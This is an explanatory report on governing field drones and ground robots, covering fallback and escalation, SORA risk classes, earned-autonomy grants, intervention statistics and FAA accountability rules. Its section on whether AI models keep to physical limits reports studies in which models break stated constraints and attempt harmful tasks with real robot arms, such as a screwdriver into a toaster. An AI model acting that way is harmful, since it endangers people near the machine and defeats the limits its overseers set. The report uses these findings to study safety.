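# Governing autonomous drones and ground robots in the field: who answers, when people step in, and how actions are audited

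## The machines, the people around them and the decisions to be governed

Organisations use drones and ground robots to inspect power lines, deliver parcels, spray crops, search for missing people and patrol fences. Many of these machines are semi-autonomous, meaning that onboard software controls their moment-to-moment movement while people set the task, watch from a distance and step in when something goes wrong. Governing them means deciding who may send a machine where, who answers for what it does, how people can intervene in time, and what records to keep.

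Suppliers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics in *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The figure covers a sample of 238 suppliers, and the federation does not project it to the whole industry. It is also a rough guide to outdoor use, because the three largest groups are logistics, hospitality and cleaning robots. For drones, *Drone Normalization* (2026), a strategy report from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, lists over 2,000 agricultural operators and seven certified under Part 135, the air-carrier rules that cover delivery for payment. AirData, which sells fleet-management software, claims more than 120 energy and utility organisations as users, according to T&D World's *AirData Reports Growth in Utility and Energy Sector Drone Programs*.

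### How a semi-autonomous machine works

Engineers usually describe the software as a loop of sensing, planning and acting. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop for road vehicles, but it applies equally well to a robot on a farm track. Sensing starts with cameras and lidar, a scanner that measures distance with laser light. The software uses their data to work out where the machine is and which way it faces, detect the objects around it, and predict where the moving ones will go. Planning then moves from the general to the specific, choosing a route to the destination, a behaviour such as waiting or overtaking, a collision-free path, and a speed for each part of that path. Acting turns the plan into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes, or for a drone's motors.

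A drone or ground robot can only estimate its position. A drone in open sky can rely on satellite positioning, but a ground robot under trees or beside a steel building gets a poor satellite signal, so its software also counts wheel turns and matches lidar scans against a map. An error of half a metre hardly matters when a drone photographs a pylon from ten metres away, but it can put a ground robot in a ditch.

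Each stage works on what the previous stage produced, so an early mistake can lead to a reasonable response to the wrong situation. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites the driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. The perception software misclassified the situation, and the planner began to pull over, which is normally the cautious thing to do, when the car should have stayed where it was.

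In *Autonomous Aerial Drones Connecting Public Safety*, Sheh, Harriss and Geappen describe the usual radio link for police and fire service drones. A control unit, often handheld, sends commands to the drone and receives images, location and heading. Most of these links use shared radio bands, where they compete with other traffic. Some drones instead wait in weatherproof rooftop docks and fly for a distant control centre, and a number of these now use 4G and 5G phone networks. Delay on the link can prevent a person from reacting to a surprise in time, so some drones assess the ground and choose their own landing spot, and may override the person in doing so. A ground robot that loses its link can usually stop, but a drone has to land before its battery runs out.

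### Who does what: four arrangements

A person in a control room can relate to a machine in four ways, and all four may apply to the same robot over one morning.

In *remote driving*, a distant person controls the machine's movement directly. In *remote assistance*, the machine keeps control of its movement and the person supplies something the software lacks, such as the fact that a dark patch ahead is a shadow. Shi and colleagues separate the two by what happens to the person's input inside the vehicle. It is remote driving if the input goes straight to the controllers or motors, at the act stage, and remote assistance if the software takes it in while sensing or planning and can still check or override it. In their example, a vehicle meets an object it cannot interpret, and the person uses a steering wheel and pedals to show whether they would steer round it or carry on. If the vehicle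 treats this only as information about the object, it is remote assistance, even though the person is using driving controls.

A remote driver takes over the job of watching for collisions, but a remote assistant formally does not. BSI (2023), the British standards body, excludes driving, fallback and any immediate safety-critical intervention from its definition of remote assistance, so an organisation that staffs a control room only for assistance cannot count on the same people to intervene in an emergency. In practice, a single click can still shift most of the responsibility for safety to the assistant. Shi and colleagues point out that when an assistant marks a stretch of ground as drivable, the software may ignore an object it had already detected there, and its collision avoidance may become unreliable. They treat continuous monitoring as mandatory when such advice takes the vehicle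 outside the conditions it was built for.

*Supervision with the power to intervene* requires less minute-by-minute effort from a person. The machine carries out its task while someone, often watching several machines at once, can stop it, redirect it or take control. *MOSAIC* (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026) tested this outdoors in a mock lunar survey with five robots and one person. The software could generate tasks and distribute them among the robots, while the person could also assign tasks or steer a single robot directly. Although one robot failed completely, the team finished 82.3% of its assigned tasks. This was a single experiment run by the system's developers.

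The remaining arrangement is *unsupervised operation within limits*, in which nobody watches the machine live. For example, a robot makes its nightly round inside a fenced substation, and somebody looks at the images in the morning. People make all their decisions before the round begins, when they set the limits and choose what the robot does if it gets stuck.

The effect of losing the radio link depends on how much the machine relies on people. A remotely driven machine must stop by itself because nobody is driving it. A machine that needs assistance keeps waiting, preferably somewhere harmless. A supervised machine may be able to carry on, but nobody can stop it, so its owner should decide beforehand whether that is acceptable. With an unsupervised machine, people may first learn of a problem when an expected report doesn't arrive.

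### What the word "autonomous" leaves out

Sellers and journalists call very different machines "autonomous". TechRadar's *These 4kg drones land on live 420 kV power lines to recharge* (2026) uses the word for drones from Nomadic, a Munich company, that clamp themselves to energised cables and take measurements there. The drones may well take these measurements without human involvement, but moving them to another section of line still takes a person. Nomadic plans to let customers do this remotely next year, so they would no longer have to fetch a drone and set it out again.

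Sheh and colleagues instead classify autonomy by which decisions the software makes. At their control level, it turns "fly forward" into motor speeds and corrects for the wind. At the task level, it flies the drone around obstacles to a chosen point or follows a moving object. At the mission level, a person might specify only the boundary of a crash scene and the detail required. The drone then maps the scene roughly, works out where it needs closer pictures, and plans and flies a second route to take them. Almost every drone in police or fire service has some autonomy at the control level, but far fewer have any at the mission level.

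A single automation grade is a poor way to compare drones that do different jobs in different conditions. SAE International, an engineering society, grades road vehicles from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). On that scale, a drone that only has to fly to a fixed point on a clear day and hover there could claim Level 5 with modest abilities. A drone that relays radio for crews moving about in a mountain wildfire, through smoke and shifting wind, would need very advanced abilities to earn the same grade.

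A useful statement about a machine's autonomy names the task, the place and the conditions, so that people can check it. "This robot may inspect poles on the north track, in wind below 50 km/h, with a supervisor on duty" does this, whereas "This robot is autonomous" leaves out all three. The *operating limits* of a machine are the places, weather, tasks and conditions in which it may act by itself. An *authorisation* is permission for a given machine to do a given task at a given site with a stated degree of autonomy.

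### A power company and the people involved

A hypothetical power company inspects its network after storms. It has 10 drones, 30 ground robots, one control room, and repair crews on the roads. The drones look at lines and pylons from above. The ground robots drive along the service tracks, photograph poles and equipment, and take thermal images of connections that may be overheating.

Companies already do part of this. The US utility PSEG sent drones out after severe thunderstorms in July, according to its *Using Drones To Help Strengthen Reliability and Safety Across New Jersey* (2026). In one case they surveyed a backyard that was hard to reach, which the company estimates cut the outage by several hours. PSEG also has FAA approval for docked drones to fly beyond visual line of sight, meaning out of view of the people responsible for them. A general rule for such flights has been under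 regulatory review since 10 July, and the FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue it, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026). Current US rules, as summarised in *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical operations, allow a person to control only one small drone at a time without a waiver, so an American company would need one to assign ten to a single pilot.

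The *operator* is the organisation that runs the machines, in this case the power company. Robotics papers often use the word for the person at the controls, which can obscure who runs the operation. A *supervisor* is the person who watches one or more machines, usually remotely, and can intervene. The *field crew* works on site beside the machines. Other parties include the manufacturer, the suppliers of software and data, and bystanders, who may not know about the operation until they see a robot.

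| Who | Before a mission | During it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Authorises machines for tasks and sites; says who answers for what | Keeps enough supervisors on shift; suspends work if conditions worsen | Investigates; changes or withdraws authorisations |
| Supervisor | Checks route, weather and machine; releases the mission | Answers requests, intervenes, passes decisions upwards | Notes why she stepped in, or why she did not |
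| Field crew | Tells the control room where it will work | Keeps clear of machines or stops them; makes the site safe | Confirms the damage; reports near misses |
| Manufacturer | Sets design limits; builds in the emergency behaviour | Usually decides nothing live | Explains faults, repairs them, warns other customers |
| Software or data supplier | Chooses what the software can recognise and how often the map changes | May push an update or suffer an outage | Identifies the version in use; corrects errors |
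| Bystanders | May grant access to land | Move aside, or walk into the path | Complain, give evidence, claim for damage |

The people in the first column determine much of a robot's behaviour, but they will be elsewhere when something goes wrong. Sheh and colleagues say governance should start even earlier, when an organisation is debating whether to buy a system and which one.

### One robot, one ordinary run, one fallen cable

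On the morning after a storm, a supervisor sends a ground robot along four kilometres of service track. It stops at each pole to take pictures. She has several other robots on her screen and does not intervene. The software flags two images, and a maintenance engineer looks at them that afternoon.

Even this run contains decisions that somebody may question later. If an insulator fails three weeks later, people will want to know whether the robot photographed it, which software version analysed the picture, and whether anyone looked at it. The company therefore keeps *decision records*, even for uneventful days, of the inputs, options, choice, software version and human messages behind a machine's action. An *audit* checks these records, and daily practice, against what the company authorised, whether or not anything went wrong.

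The next morning something thin lies across the track. The software cannot identify it as a branch or a cable. This is an *exception*, a situation that the machine cannot, or may not be able to, handle within its authorisation. The robot starts its *fallback*, which is what it does by itself until a human answers. It stops, reverses fifteen metres, parks on the verge and sends an alert with pictures. The parked state is its *minimal risk condition*, the stable state that a fallback is meant to reach. AVSC (2023), a driverless-vehicle industry body, uses the same term for the state that a vehicle should reach when circumstances exceed what its designers planned for.

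The supervisor sees at once that it is a cable, but she cannot tell whether it is live, and a better camera would not help. Her controls would let her mark the ground as drivable, draw a detour or steer the robot past, but she is not authorised to do any of these near a fallen line. She locks the robot in place and passes the decision to the network engineer, who can switch the line off. Passing a decision from a machine to a person, or from one person to another with more authority, is called *escalation*. The engineer isolates the line and sends a crew. The supervisor lets the robot go on only after the crew leader has tested the cable, made it safe, cleared the track and reported that everyone is out of the way.

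The decision has passed through four parties, including the robot's software, in perhaps an hour. The record of each handover should include the time, what the person handing over could see, and what they told the next person. Without the crew leader's message, for example, nobody could later tell whether the supervisor restarted a two-hundred-kilo machine while people were still on the track.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

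*Responsibility* for a task is the duty to do it properly. *Accountability* means having to explain events to someone entitled to ask, and having to bear the consequences. *Legal liability* means that the law can make a person or company pay compensation or face a penalty. The rules differ between countries, and liability sometimes arises without fault. Yang and colleagues treat liability for injury and damage as something accountability must cover once software acts through a physical machine. Accountability and liability still need separate names because they can fall on different people.

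Suppose the verge where the robot parked was the mouth of a farm drive, and the farmer's van hit the robot before dawn. An engineer at the power company was responsible for choosing safe parking places, and she overlooked the drive. The supervisor, the only person named in the log, was responsible for answering the alert, and she did so within two minutes. The head of field operations signed the authorisation. He is accountable, which means he has to explain to the board and the safety regulator why an unlit robot could stop there, and he may lose permission to run robots at night. The farmer's claim for the van will most likely go against the company, which may try to recover some of the money from the manufacturer if the robot's warning lights had failed.

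## Authorising a machine for a task at a site

The robot that parked in the entrance to the farm drive worked as designed. Nobody had asked whether it should park there in the dark, and testing how well it parked would not have settled that question.

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, base their proposal on this difference. They treat capability as a property of the machine, and permission as a relation between the machine, the place, the people there and its oversight arrangements. In their example, a care-home resident asks a robot for her insulin. The robot may be able to fetch it, but it is not permitted to hand out medicine, so it should decline, alert a nurse and log the request.

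A supplier can rule out a use before the operator has looked at the site. In *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model card for software that plans a robot's steps, Google DeepMind credits the software with a precise understanding of physical surroundings but forbids customers to use it for safety-critical work. The ban covers transport and other areas where a malfunction could foreseeably kill or injure someone or damage property. Using the software in a 200 kg robot near repair crews would probably fall under the ban, however well the robot did in a trial.

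### From a request to a permission

Suppose the power company wants a robot to inspect 62 poles along its north track. Someone first has to describe the task in enough detail that two people would agree whether a given run falls within it. "Inspect the north track" is too vague, because it leaves open whether the robot may leave the gravel for a better picture or carry on after dark.

The engineers should then list the hazards together with people who know the track. A line worker can point out where the verge gives way in wet weather, and a farmer can mention that he moves cattle across at six in the morning. The list should include harm that a robot could cause while working as designed, such as blocking an ambulance's only way in when it correctly stops for a cow.

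For each hazard, the company sets an operating limit, changes the robot or the route, or accepts the risk and records who accepted it. Yang and colleagues, who survey the whole life cycle of such machines, say that operational boundaries should be set during research and design, before an operator receives the machine. An operator can tighten the limits it inherits, but it usually lacks the test evidence to justify loosening them.

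The company next decides how much autonomy to allow, and on a new site it makes sense to start with less than it eventually wants. The robot might drive itself between poles while one supervisor watches only that robot and approves each road crossing. Ordinary runs produce few exceptions, so staff should stage some during this period. They can lay a dead cable across the gravel, push a dummy out from behind a hedge, or cut the radio link in the dip where the signal is weakest.

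If the supervised runs go well, the company can widen the permission, preferably one condition at a time. If it adds night work and a second track in the same week, it won't know which caused any increase in problems. It should also write down in advance what would lead it to narrow or end the permission, including findings from an investigation. Anyone on the field crew should be able to suspend a robot immediately, but only the person who signed the authorisation should be able to return it to work.

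### Drones: ground risk, air risk, assurance and containment

Drone operators in many countries follow a published version of this procedure, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems, a group of aviation regulators, issued version 2.5 in 2024, and the EU and the UK have adopted versions of it. SORA has ten steps, starting with a description of the operation and ending with a file of evidence for the regulator.

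The operator first assesses *ground risk* by looking up a class in a table, using the drone's size and top speed and the population density below. A drone between one and three metres across, flying no faster than 35 metres per second, is in class 4 over land with 5 to 50 people per square kilometre, and in class 6 over a small town with 500 to 5,000 per square kilometre. The operator can lower the class with evidence that most people will be under roofs, that the drone will fly when few people are around, or that a parachute will soften the impact. Above class 7, SORA no longer applies, and the drone needs the kind of certification that crewed aircraft have.

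*Air risk* is the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. It runs from class a, for airspace where such meetings are very unlikely, to class d, which includes busy controlled airspace. Low flight outside controlled airspace normally falls into class b over countryside and class c over a town. The operator may argue for a lower class if local traffic is thinner than the table assumes. The operator then shows how the drone or its pilot will avoid any remaining traffic. On the morning after a storm, the default class may understate the risk, because helicopters may be inspecting the same lines at the same height.

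The two classes together give an *assurance level*, which SORA calls a SAIL, from I to VI. This level determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, which cover areas such as maintenance, crew training, the radio link and protection against human error. At low robustness, the operator's own declaration that it meets an objective is often enough. Medium robustness requires supporting evidence, and high robustness requires a check by a competent third party.

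| The power company's flight | Ground risk | Air risk | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line across farmland | 4 | b | III |
| Same line, with a parachute backed by test evidence | 3 | b | II |
| Line over a small town | 6 | c | V |

The same drone and pilot therefore need far stronger evidence for the town than for the farmland, although the drone's abilities haven't changed.

*Containment* concerns the people next to the flight area. The operator defines the volume in which the drone may fly, adds room to recover from a problem, and puts a buffer on the ground around it. The adjacent area starts at the outer edge of the buffer and extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. A drone with a top speed of 20 metres per second would cover 3.6 kilometres in that time, so the minimum applies and a town 4 kilometres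 from the buffer is in the adjacent area. The more people live in the adjacent area, the more reliable the operator's means of keeping the drone in must be, for example a boundary in the flight software and a separate way to cut the motors.

SORA concerns harm to uninvolved people on the ground and in other aircraft. It does not address whether the company's drone can recognise a broken insulator, whether householders object to the camera, or how close the drone may come to the company's own line workers.

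### Ground robots: product standards and a walk along the route

Ground robots have no equivalent table for looking up the level of evidence required for a given machine at a given site. The operator has to combine product standards with its own assessment of the site.

ISO 12100, a general machinery standard, supplies the method, which is to identify hazards, estimate how severe and likely the harm is, and reduce the risk by design before relying on guards or warnings. Other standards cover specific types of machine. Eide and Holt list ISO 10218, revised in 2025, for industrial robots, ISO 13482 for personal care robots, and a draft, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance, such as humanoids. ISO 17757 covers autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, and ISO 18497 covers automated farm machinery. None of these clearly covers a wheeled inspection robot on a track shared with farmers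 and walkers.

Eide and Holt criticise the robot standards for covering a machine's physical behaviour, such as how hard it hits someone and how it stops, but not whether it can recognise the limits of its authority or cope with an ambiguous instruction. Their claim that no existing framework puts the difference between capability and permission into practice goes too far, because SORA does much of this for drones. The operator applies for a particular operation, with particular equipment, over a particular kind of area. Their criticism is much stronger for ground robots.

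An operator can still follow SORA's steps while walking the route, using the robot's speed and mass in place of the drone's size. A 200-kilo robot carries 225 joules at 1.5 metres per second and 900 joules at twice that speed. Stopping distance also depends on the surface. If the robot takes half a second to react and brakes at one metre per second squared, it needs 1.9 metres to stop from 1.5 metres per second. If wet gravel halves the braking, it needs 3 metres. At a blind bend with 2 metres of clear view, the operator therefore needs to lower the speed limit in rain or keep the robot off that part of the route.

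The walk should also cover where people join the track, where the radio fails, which parking places block someone's way, and what lies downhill in case the brakes fail. The resulting permission might let robot 14, running software version 6.2, inspect poles 1 to 62 until 31 March, in daylight, in wind below 50 km/h, and at no more than 1.5 metres per second. Someone in the control room can check every item on the morning of a run.

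### Levels of Earned Autonomy

Eide and Holt propose a more formal permission scheme, *Levels of Earned Autonomy*. It is the top layer of their proposal, above tests of the AI model and an independent certification of the complete robot. Eide and Holt work for Wybe Labs, which wrote both the permission and certification schemes. Their September 2026 preprint has not been peer reviewed, and neither scheme is an adopted standard. Wybe Labs is taking public comments on the permission scheme until 30 November 2026.

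The scheme grades permissions, called *grants*, rather than robots. Each grant covers one identified robot doing one class of task at one site, so a robot can hold several grants at different levels. The autonomy scale runs from A0, where a person drives the robot remotely, through supervised work at A2 and conditional autonomy at A3, to unrestricted autonomy at A5. The scheme allows no A5 grants, on the grounds that there is no evidence to support them.

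Other conditions cap the level. A robot that physically helps a person can't go above A2 and needs live supervision. One that keeps learning on site can't go above A3, and one that learns from a whole fleet normally can't go above A2. Evidence from a controlled industrial site doesn't count towards a grant in a care institution, and evidence from an institution doesn't count towards one in a private home. The scheme covers only these three environments, so it doesn't cover a track across open farmland.

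A new grant is *provisional*. It becomes *earned* after supervised work that meets set thresholds. If the robot's figures fall below the required level, the grant is automatically *suspended* and drops one autonomy level. A near miss or a minor injury also triggers suspension. The grant is *revoked* after an injury that needs treatment or any harm to a vulnerable person.

Automatic suspension is probably the most useful idea in the scheme. After a storm, when thousands of customers have no power, a manager has strong reasons to keep using a robot she has doubts about for one more day. A rule she agreed to before the storm removes that choice. Suspension still depends on someone reporting the near miss, and the person best placed to report it may be the one who wants the robot back at work.

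### What 400 supervised hours can prove

For conditional autonomy in an institution with people nearby, Eide and Holt propose requiring at least 400 supervised hours and at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, counting only interventions that the robot's behaviour caused. The robot must also follow its fallback procedure, a fixed sequence of steps, at least 98% of the time, and have no unresolved incidents as severe as a near miss or worse. Eide and Holt call these numbers informed proposals and don't claim to have derived them from data.

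A rate of 0.25 per 100 hours allows one intervention in 400 hours. One intervention is weak evidence of the robot's true rate, because a worse robot could also have needed only one by chance. The usual way to measure this uncertainty assumes that interventions happen independently and at a constant average rate, so their number follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number over the trial is *m*, the chance of seeing none is e^(−m), and the chance of seeing at most one is e^(−m)(1 + m). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing as few interventions as the trial did.

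For one intervention, e^(−m)(1 + m) equals 0.05 when *m* is about 4.74. Dividing 4.74 by 400 hours gives 1.19 interventions per 100 hours, nearly five times the threshold of 0.25. For no interventions, *m* is about 3.00, so a trial would have to run for about 1,200 hours without an intervention to support a rate of 0.25 per 100 hours.

| Interventions seen | 95% upper bound after 400 hours, per 100 hours | Hours needed to show 0.25 per 100 hours |
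|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | about 1,200 |
| 1 | 1.19 | about 1,900 |
| 2 | 1.57 | about 2,520 |

The same formula gives the probability of passing. A robot that truly needs help 0.5 times per 100 hours, twice the threshold, passes the 400-hour trial 41% of the time. One that needs help twice per 100 hours passes only 0.3% of the time, so the trial does screen out bad machines. But it also fails about a quarter of the time when a robot's true rate is exactly at the threshold of 0.25. If the company repeated the check every 400 hours, it would suspend such a robot after about a quarter of the checks, even though the robot's true rate had not changed.

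The fallback threshold has a similar weakness. If the robot meets 20 exceptions during the trial and handles all of them correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. Showing with the same confidence that it handles at least 98% of exceptions correctly would take about 149 without a failure. The practical way to collect that many is to stage them.

All of this assumes a constant rate, but the rate varies in field work. Interventions cluster, because one washed-out culvert can stop the robot every morning for a week. The rate also changes when the robot moves to a track with more walkers or when the software that detects them is updated. At six hours a day, 1,200 hours take 200 days, and by then the robot may have run four software versions through two seasons, so the total would not describe any one version in any one set of conditions.

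An operator with 30 similar robots may want to pool their hours, because each robot would then need only 40. The pooled record provides some evidence about faults the robots share, such as a detector that misses thin wires. It provides little about a hidden drop on a track that only one of them has used. The company could use fleet hours as evidence about the software and still require a shorter supervised period, with staged exceptions, at each new site.

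The number of interventions also depends on the supervisor. A nervous supervisor steps in early, which makes the robot look worse, while an inattentive one misses problems, which makes it look better. Someone other than the manager seeking the authorisation should decide which interventions the robot caused.

### Do AI models keep to physical limits?

Some robots now use large AI models to interpret instructions and choose actions. An operator might rely on limits written into the model's instructions to keep the robot safe. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) used a set of tests called ASIMOV-2.0 to measure how well models follow such limits.

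In the part on constraints, a model received a computer-generated picture and a written limit, for example that the robot can't lift anything over 20 kilos, and had to point to the objects the robot could safely handle. An answer counted as a violation if any point landed on an object that broke the limit. The test had 164 pairs of limit and picture, labelled by human raters, and no robot moved. Violation rates ran from 38.6% to 75% across models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that were current in September 2025. Many of the best models' errors were about what a given gripper could hold.

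The same models did much better with written descriptions of danger. In written scenarios drawn from US hospital injury reports, the three leading models named the likely injury with an average accuracy of 92.3%. With video, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and by 40 for GPT-5. Jindal and colleagues also trained a robotics model on 200 more examples of limits and pictures. It then had the lowest violation rate of all, so the weakness is at least partly fixable.

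Eide and Holt use these results to argue that models fail their insulin test. The results don't fully support that claim, because pointing at objects that are too heavy doesn't show whether a model knows who may hand out medicine.

Google has since released a test closer to that situation, ASIMOV-Agentic, which *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced in July. It measures whether a planning model refuses unsafe commands, recognises impossible tasks, and asks a person for help when unsure. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's new planning model beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. In November Google announced Gemini Robotics 2.5, which it said completed 43% more tasks safely with people close by, according to Infobae's *Google prueba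 robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026). The gains may well be real, but Google builds the models, designs the tests and publishes the scores, and Infobae notes that nobody outside the company has verified the latest scores. Google DeepMind's page *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

Work outside Google also shows progress on single decisions and trouble with longer tasks. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) found that the best models recognised unsafe single actions more than 90% of the time. When the models had to plan a long household task with several hazards, the best one produced a safe and successful plan 78.19% of the time, and the others did so less than 65% of the time.

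A robot can also finish a task unsafely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checks simulated runs against safety constraints, such as a maximum contact force. According to a summary of its results in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), 18–28% of runs were unsafe for tabletop robot software that completed its task more than 90% of the time. An operator that counts only finished inspections would miss these failures.

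Whether a model refuses a harmful request can also depend on how it controls the robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites a simulation study by Sun and colleagues in which seven leading models refused 73% of harmful requests put to them as text, but only 18–19% when they commanded the robot's arm positions or joints directly. Tests on hardware are consistent with this. Robocurve, a company that tests robots, asked models to do dangerous things with real robot arms, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra attempted 158 of 160 trials, excluding a task that involved stabbing a doll.

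None of these experiments involved an inspection robot outdoors, so their percentages don't apply to the north track. But the results are a good reason for the power company to enforce its most important limits outside the model. A speed limiter in the motor controller and a boundary that cuts the drive will work whether or not the model interprets the instruction correctly.

### Which updates reopen an authorisation

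An authorisation is based on evidence about a particular version of the machine, so it should be reopened when a change could alter what the machine detects, what it decides, how it moves, or how people can stop it. Other updates need only a quick check. If every security patch required months of new trials, operators would delay patching, which is also dangerous.

| Change | What the company does before normal work resumes |
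|---|---|
| Security patch that leaves the driving software alone | Checks that alerts and the stop command still work |
| Corrected map of one track | Supervises a run on that track |
| Heavier camera or different tyres | Measures stopping distance again; reopens if it has grown |
| New object detector or planning model | Reopens; repeats the staged exceptions; restarts the count of supervised hours |
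| New fallback behaviour | Reopens; walks the route again to check where the robot may stop |
| New control-room screen | Reopens if it changes what supervisors see or how they stop a robot |

The sensible default is what Eide and Holt call *gated updates*, where behaviour changes only through numbered releases and each release must first pass tests showing that what used to work still does. A robot that learns on site has no such releases, so its operator must either freeze the learning between reviews or accept a lower degree of autonomy. Tests should cover the exact version that will run, because a good score for an earlier version is no evidence about a later one.

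A new AI model can be released before a robot has logged enough hours on the old one. Google announced Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026 and version 2.5 on 10 November, 103 days later. A robot working six hours every day would have logged 618 hours between the two, about half of what a clean record needs to support the 0.25 threshold. The company operating the robots can keep the old version on most of them, try the new one on two under close supervision, and update the others only after those two have repeated the staged exceptions.

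Some changes also need outside approval. If the company fits its drones with a larger frame or wants to fly them over denser housing, its SORA classes may change, and it has to go back to the aviation regulator. For ground robots, the EU Machinery Regulation is due to apply from January 2027. Under it, a company can become responsible for the manufacturer's legal duties if it modifies a machine in a way the manufacturer didn't plan and this creates a hazard that needs new protective measures.

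The company can apply these rules only if it knows about a change. When a model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier may replace it without anyone touching the robot. The purchase contract should fix the version, require notice before any change, and let the company refuse or reverse an update. The robot should report its software version at the start of each run and stay parked if the version doesn't match the one in its authorisation.

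## Naming who answers for each decision

One person signs the approval for robot 14 to work on the north track, but people and software then make dozens of decisions under it every day. Someone starts each run, and someone may shorten the route. A lidar will eventually fail during a run, and a person or the software must then decide what to do. The company should settle who answers for each decision before the first mission, because after an accident everyone involved has a reason to remember the arrangement differently.

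In the US, a named pilot currently answers for each drone flight. The FAA has proposed rules for flights beyond visual line of sight under which the company would answer instead and would appoint people to defined roles.

### A named pilot for each flight

Part 107, which covers most commercial drones under 55 pounds, requires every flight to have a remote pilot in command. eCFR's *Remote pilot in command* makes this person "directly responsible" for the drone and "the final authority" on its operation. The pilot must also ensure that the drone poses no undue hazard to people or property if she loses control of it for any reason.

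The remote pilot in command doesn't have to hold the controls. FAA guidance reproduced in Rupprecht Law's *Requirement for a remote pilot certificate with a small UAS rating* lets another person handle them under certain conditions, but the pilot in command keeps the final say. The National Academies explain that even a fully preprogrammed flight needs a control link because the remote pilot still has duties during it.

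UC Drones' *Roles and Responsibilities*, the University of California's flight procedures, for example, gives the pilot the final decision to start or end a flight. She evaluates each flight in detail and must refuse any she judges unsafe. In principle, this protects her from pressure by a manager who is in a hurry.

The drawback is that she answers for things she didn't choose, because the company bought the drone, set the rota and accepted the software. Waivers, the exemptions a company needs for anything unusual, were a further problem. DroneLife reports that each had to be in one person's name, even for company-wide work, and that this person carried the responsibility and liability.

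The model is also harder to apply when one pilot flies several machines. In March 2024 the FAA allowed Hylio, which makes crop-spraying drones, to fly up to three large drones at once under a single pilot in command. One person can plausibly be the final authority over three drones above a field, but a pilot flying ten in gusting wind would be answering for flights she had barely looked at.

### A company that appoints people to roles

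The FAA published its proposed Part 108 in August 2025. *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, calls it a corporate responsibility model because the operating organisation is primarily responsible for safety and compliance. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an August 2026 analysis by the think tank CSIS, describes this as closer to how companies already manage their drones.

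The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes two roles, neither of which requires a pilot's certificate. An *operations supervisor* is responsible for overall safety and security, which includes keeping flights within the rules and the aircraft's limits and making sure staff are trained. *Flight coordinators* directly oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. The titles are confusing because the supervisor in the power company's control room does the work of a flight coordinator, while the operations supervisor is closer to the company's head of field operations.

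The FAA's proposal makes the operations supervisor "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safe operation of all the aircraft, as quoted by the training company Pilot Institute. Part 107 uses nearly the same words for the pilot of a single flight. The proposal therefore still names an individual, but that person may be off duty when a drone takes off. The operating company has to write down which decisions the supervisor keeps and which the coordinator on shift makes.

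The company is also responsible for choosing these people, and it decides whether its operations supervisor is qualified. According to Pilot Institute, a coordinator needs five hours' supervised experience on the make and model, and another five every 12 months to stay current. Five hours could be ten half-hour flights, all in fine weather. FLYING reports that pilots object to the lighter training, among other things, and a company that flies after storms should ask for more.

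Under the proposed limits on working hours, operations staff could work at most 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week. A control room that runs day and night after a storm is open 168 hours a week, so at least four people would have to share any post that is always filled. The company should therefore assign each decision to a post and use the rota to show who holds that post at any hour.

### When a flight needs a coordinator

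Summaries of the proposal differ on whether holders of the simpler permit need an operations supervisor and a qualified coordinator. The FAA's fact sheet lists both posts under certified operators, which could mean that permit holders don't need them. The NAAA, the trade association for crop-spraying pilots, reads the proposal as requiring both posts for permit and certificate holders alike. Recreational flyers would not need an operations supervisor, according to Pilot Institute.

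Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* reports that some experts complain the FAA's proposed rule is inconsistent about oversight. In some routine work, such as substation inspection, one supervisor could oversee a whole fleet if the system has passed a validation check or if there is a designated coordinator. That wording suggests that some flights could go ahead without a coordinator. In *Clear Words, Safer Skies*, Duquette, a former licensed aircraft dispatcher, criticises the ambiguous language and wants a higher standard of accountability for anyone who makes operational decisions.

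The power company can avoid the question by assigning a coordinator to every flight. This satisfies either interpretation, and the company needs someone to watch the drones anyway.

### Permits, certificates and several drones at once

Part 108 would offer a permit for lower-risk operations and a certificate for the rest. Power-line inspection would come under aerial surveying.

| | Permit | Certificate |
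|---|---|---|
| Maximum weight, with load | 110 lb | 1,320 lb |
| Drones active at once | 25 | More than 25 possible |
| Population density | Up to Category 3 | Category 4 possible |
| Safety management system | Not required | Required |
| Training | Company's own | Programme that the FAA accepts |

The company's ten drones are well within the permit's limit, so population density would decide whether it needs a permit or a certificate. According to Pilot Institute's summary, Category 3 applies within a mile of a group of 25 or more people, and Category 4 within half a mile of a group of 100 or more. A permit could cover flights along a line across farmland, but flights where the same line passes a large village would need a certificate. Operators would have to apply for a permit at least 120 days ahead, so the company could not wait until after the storm to apply.

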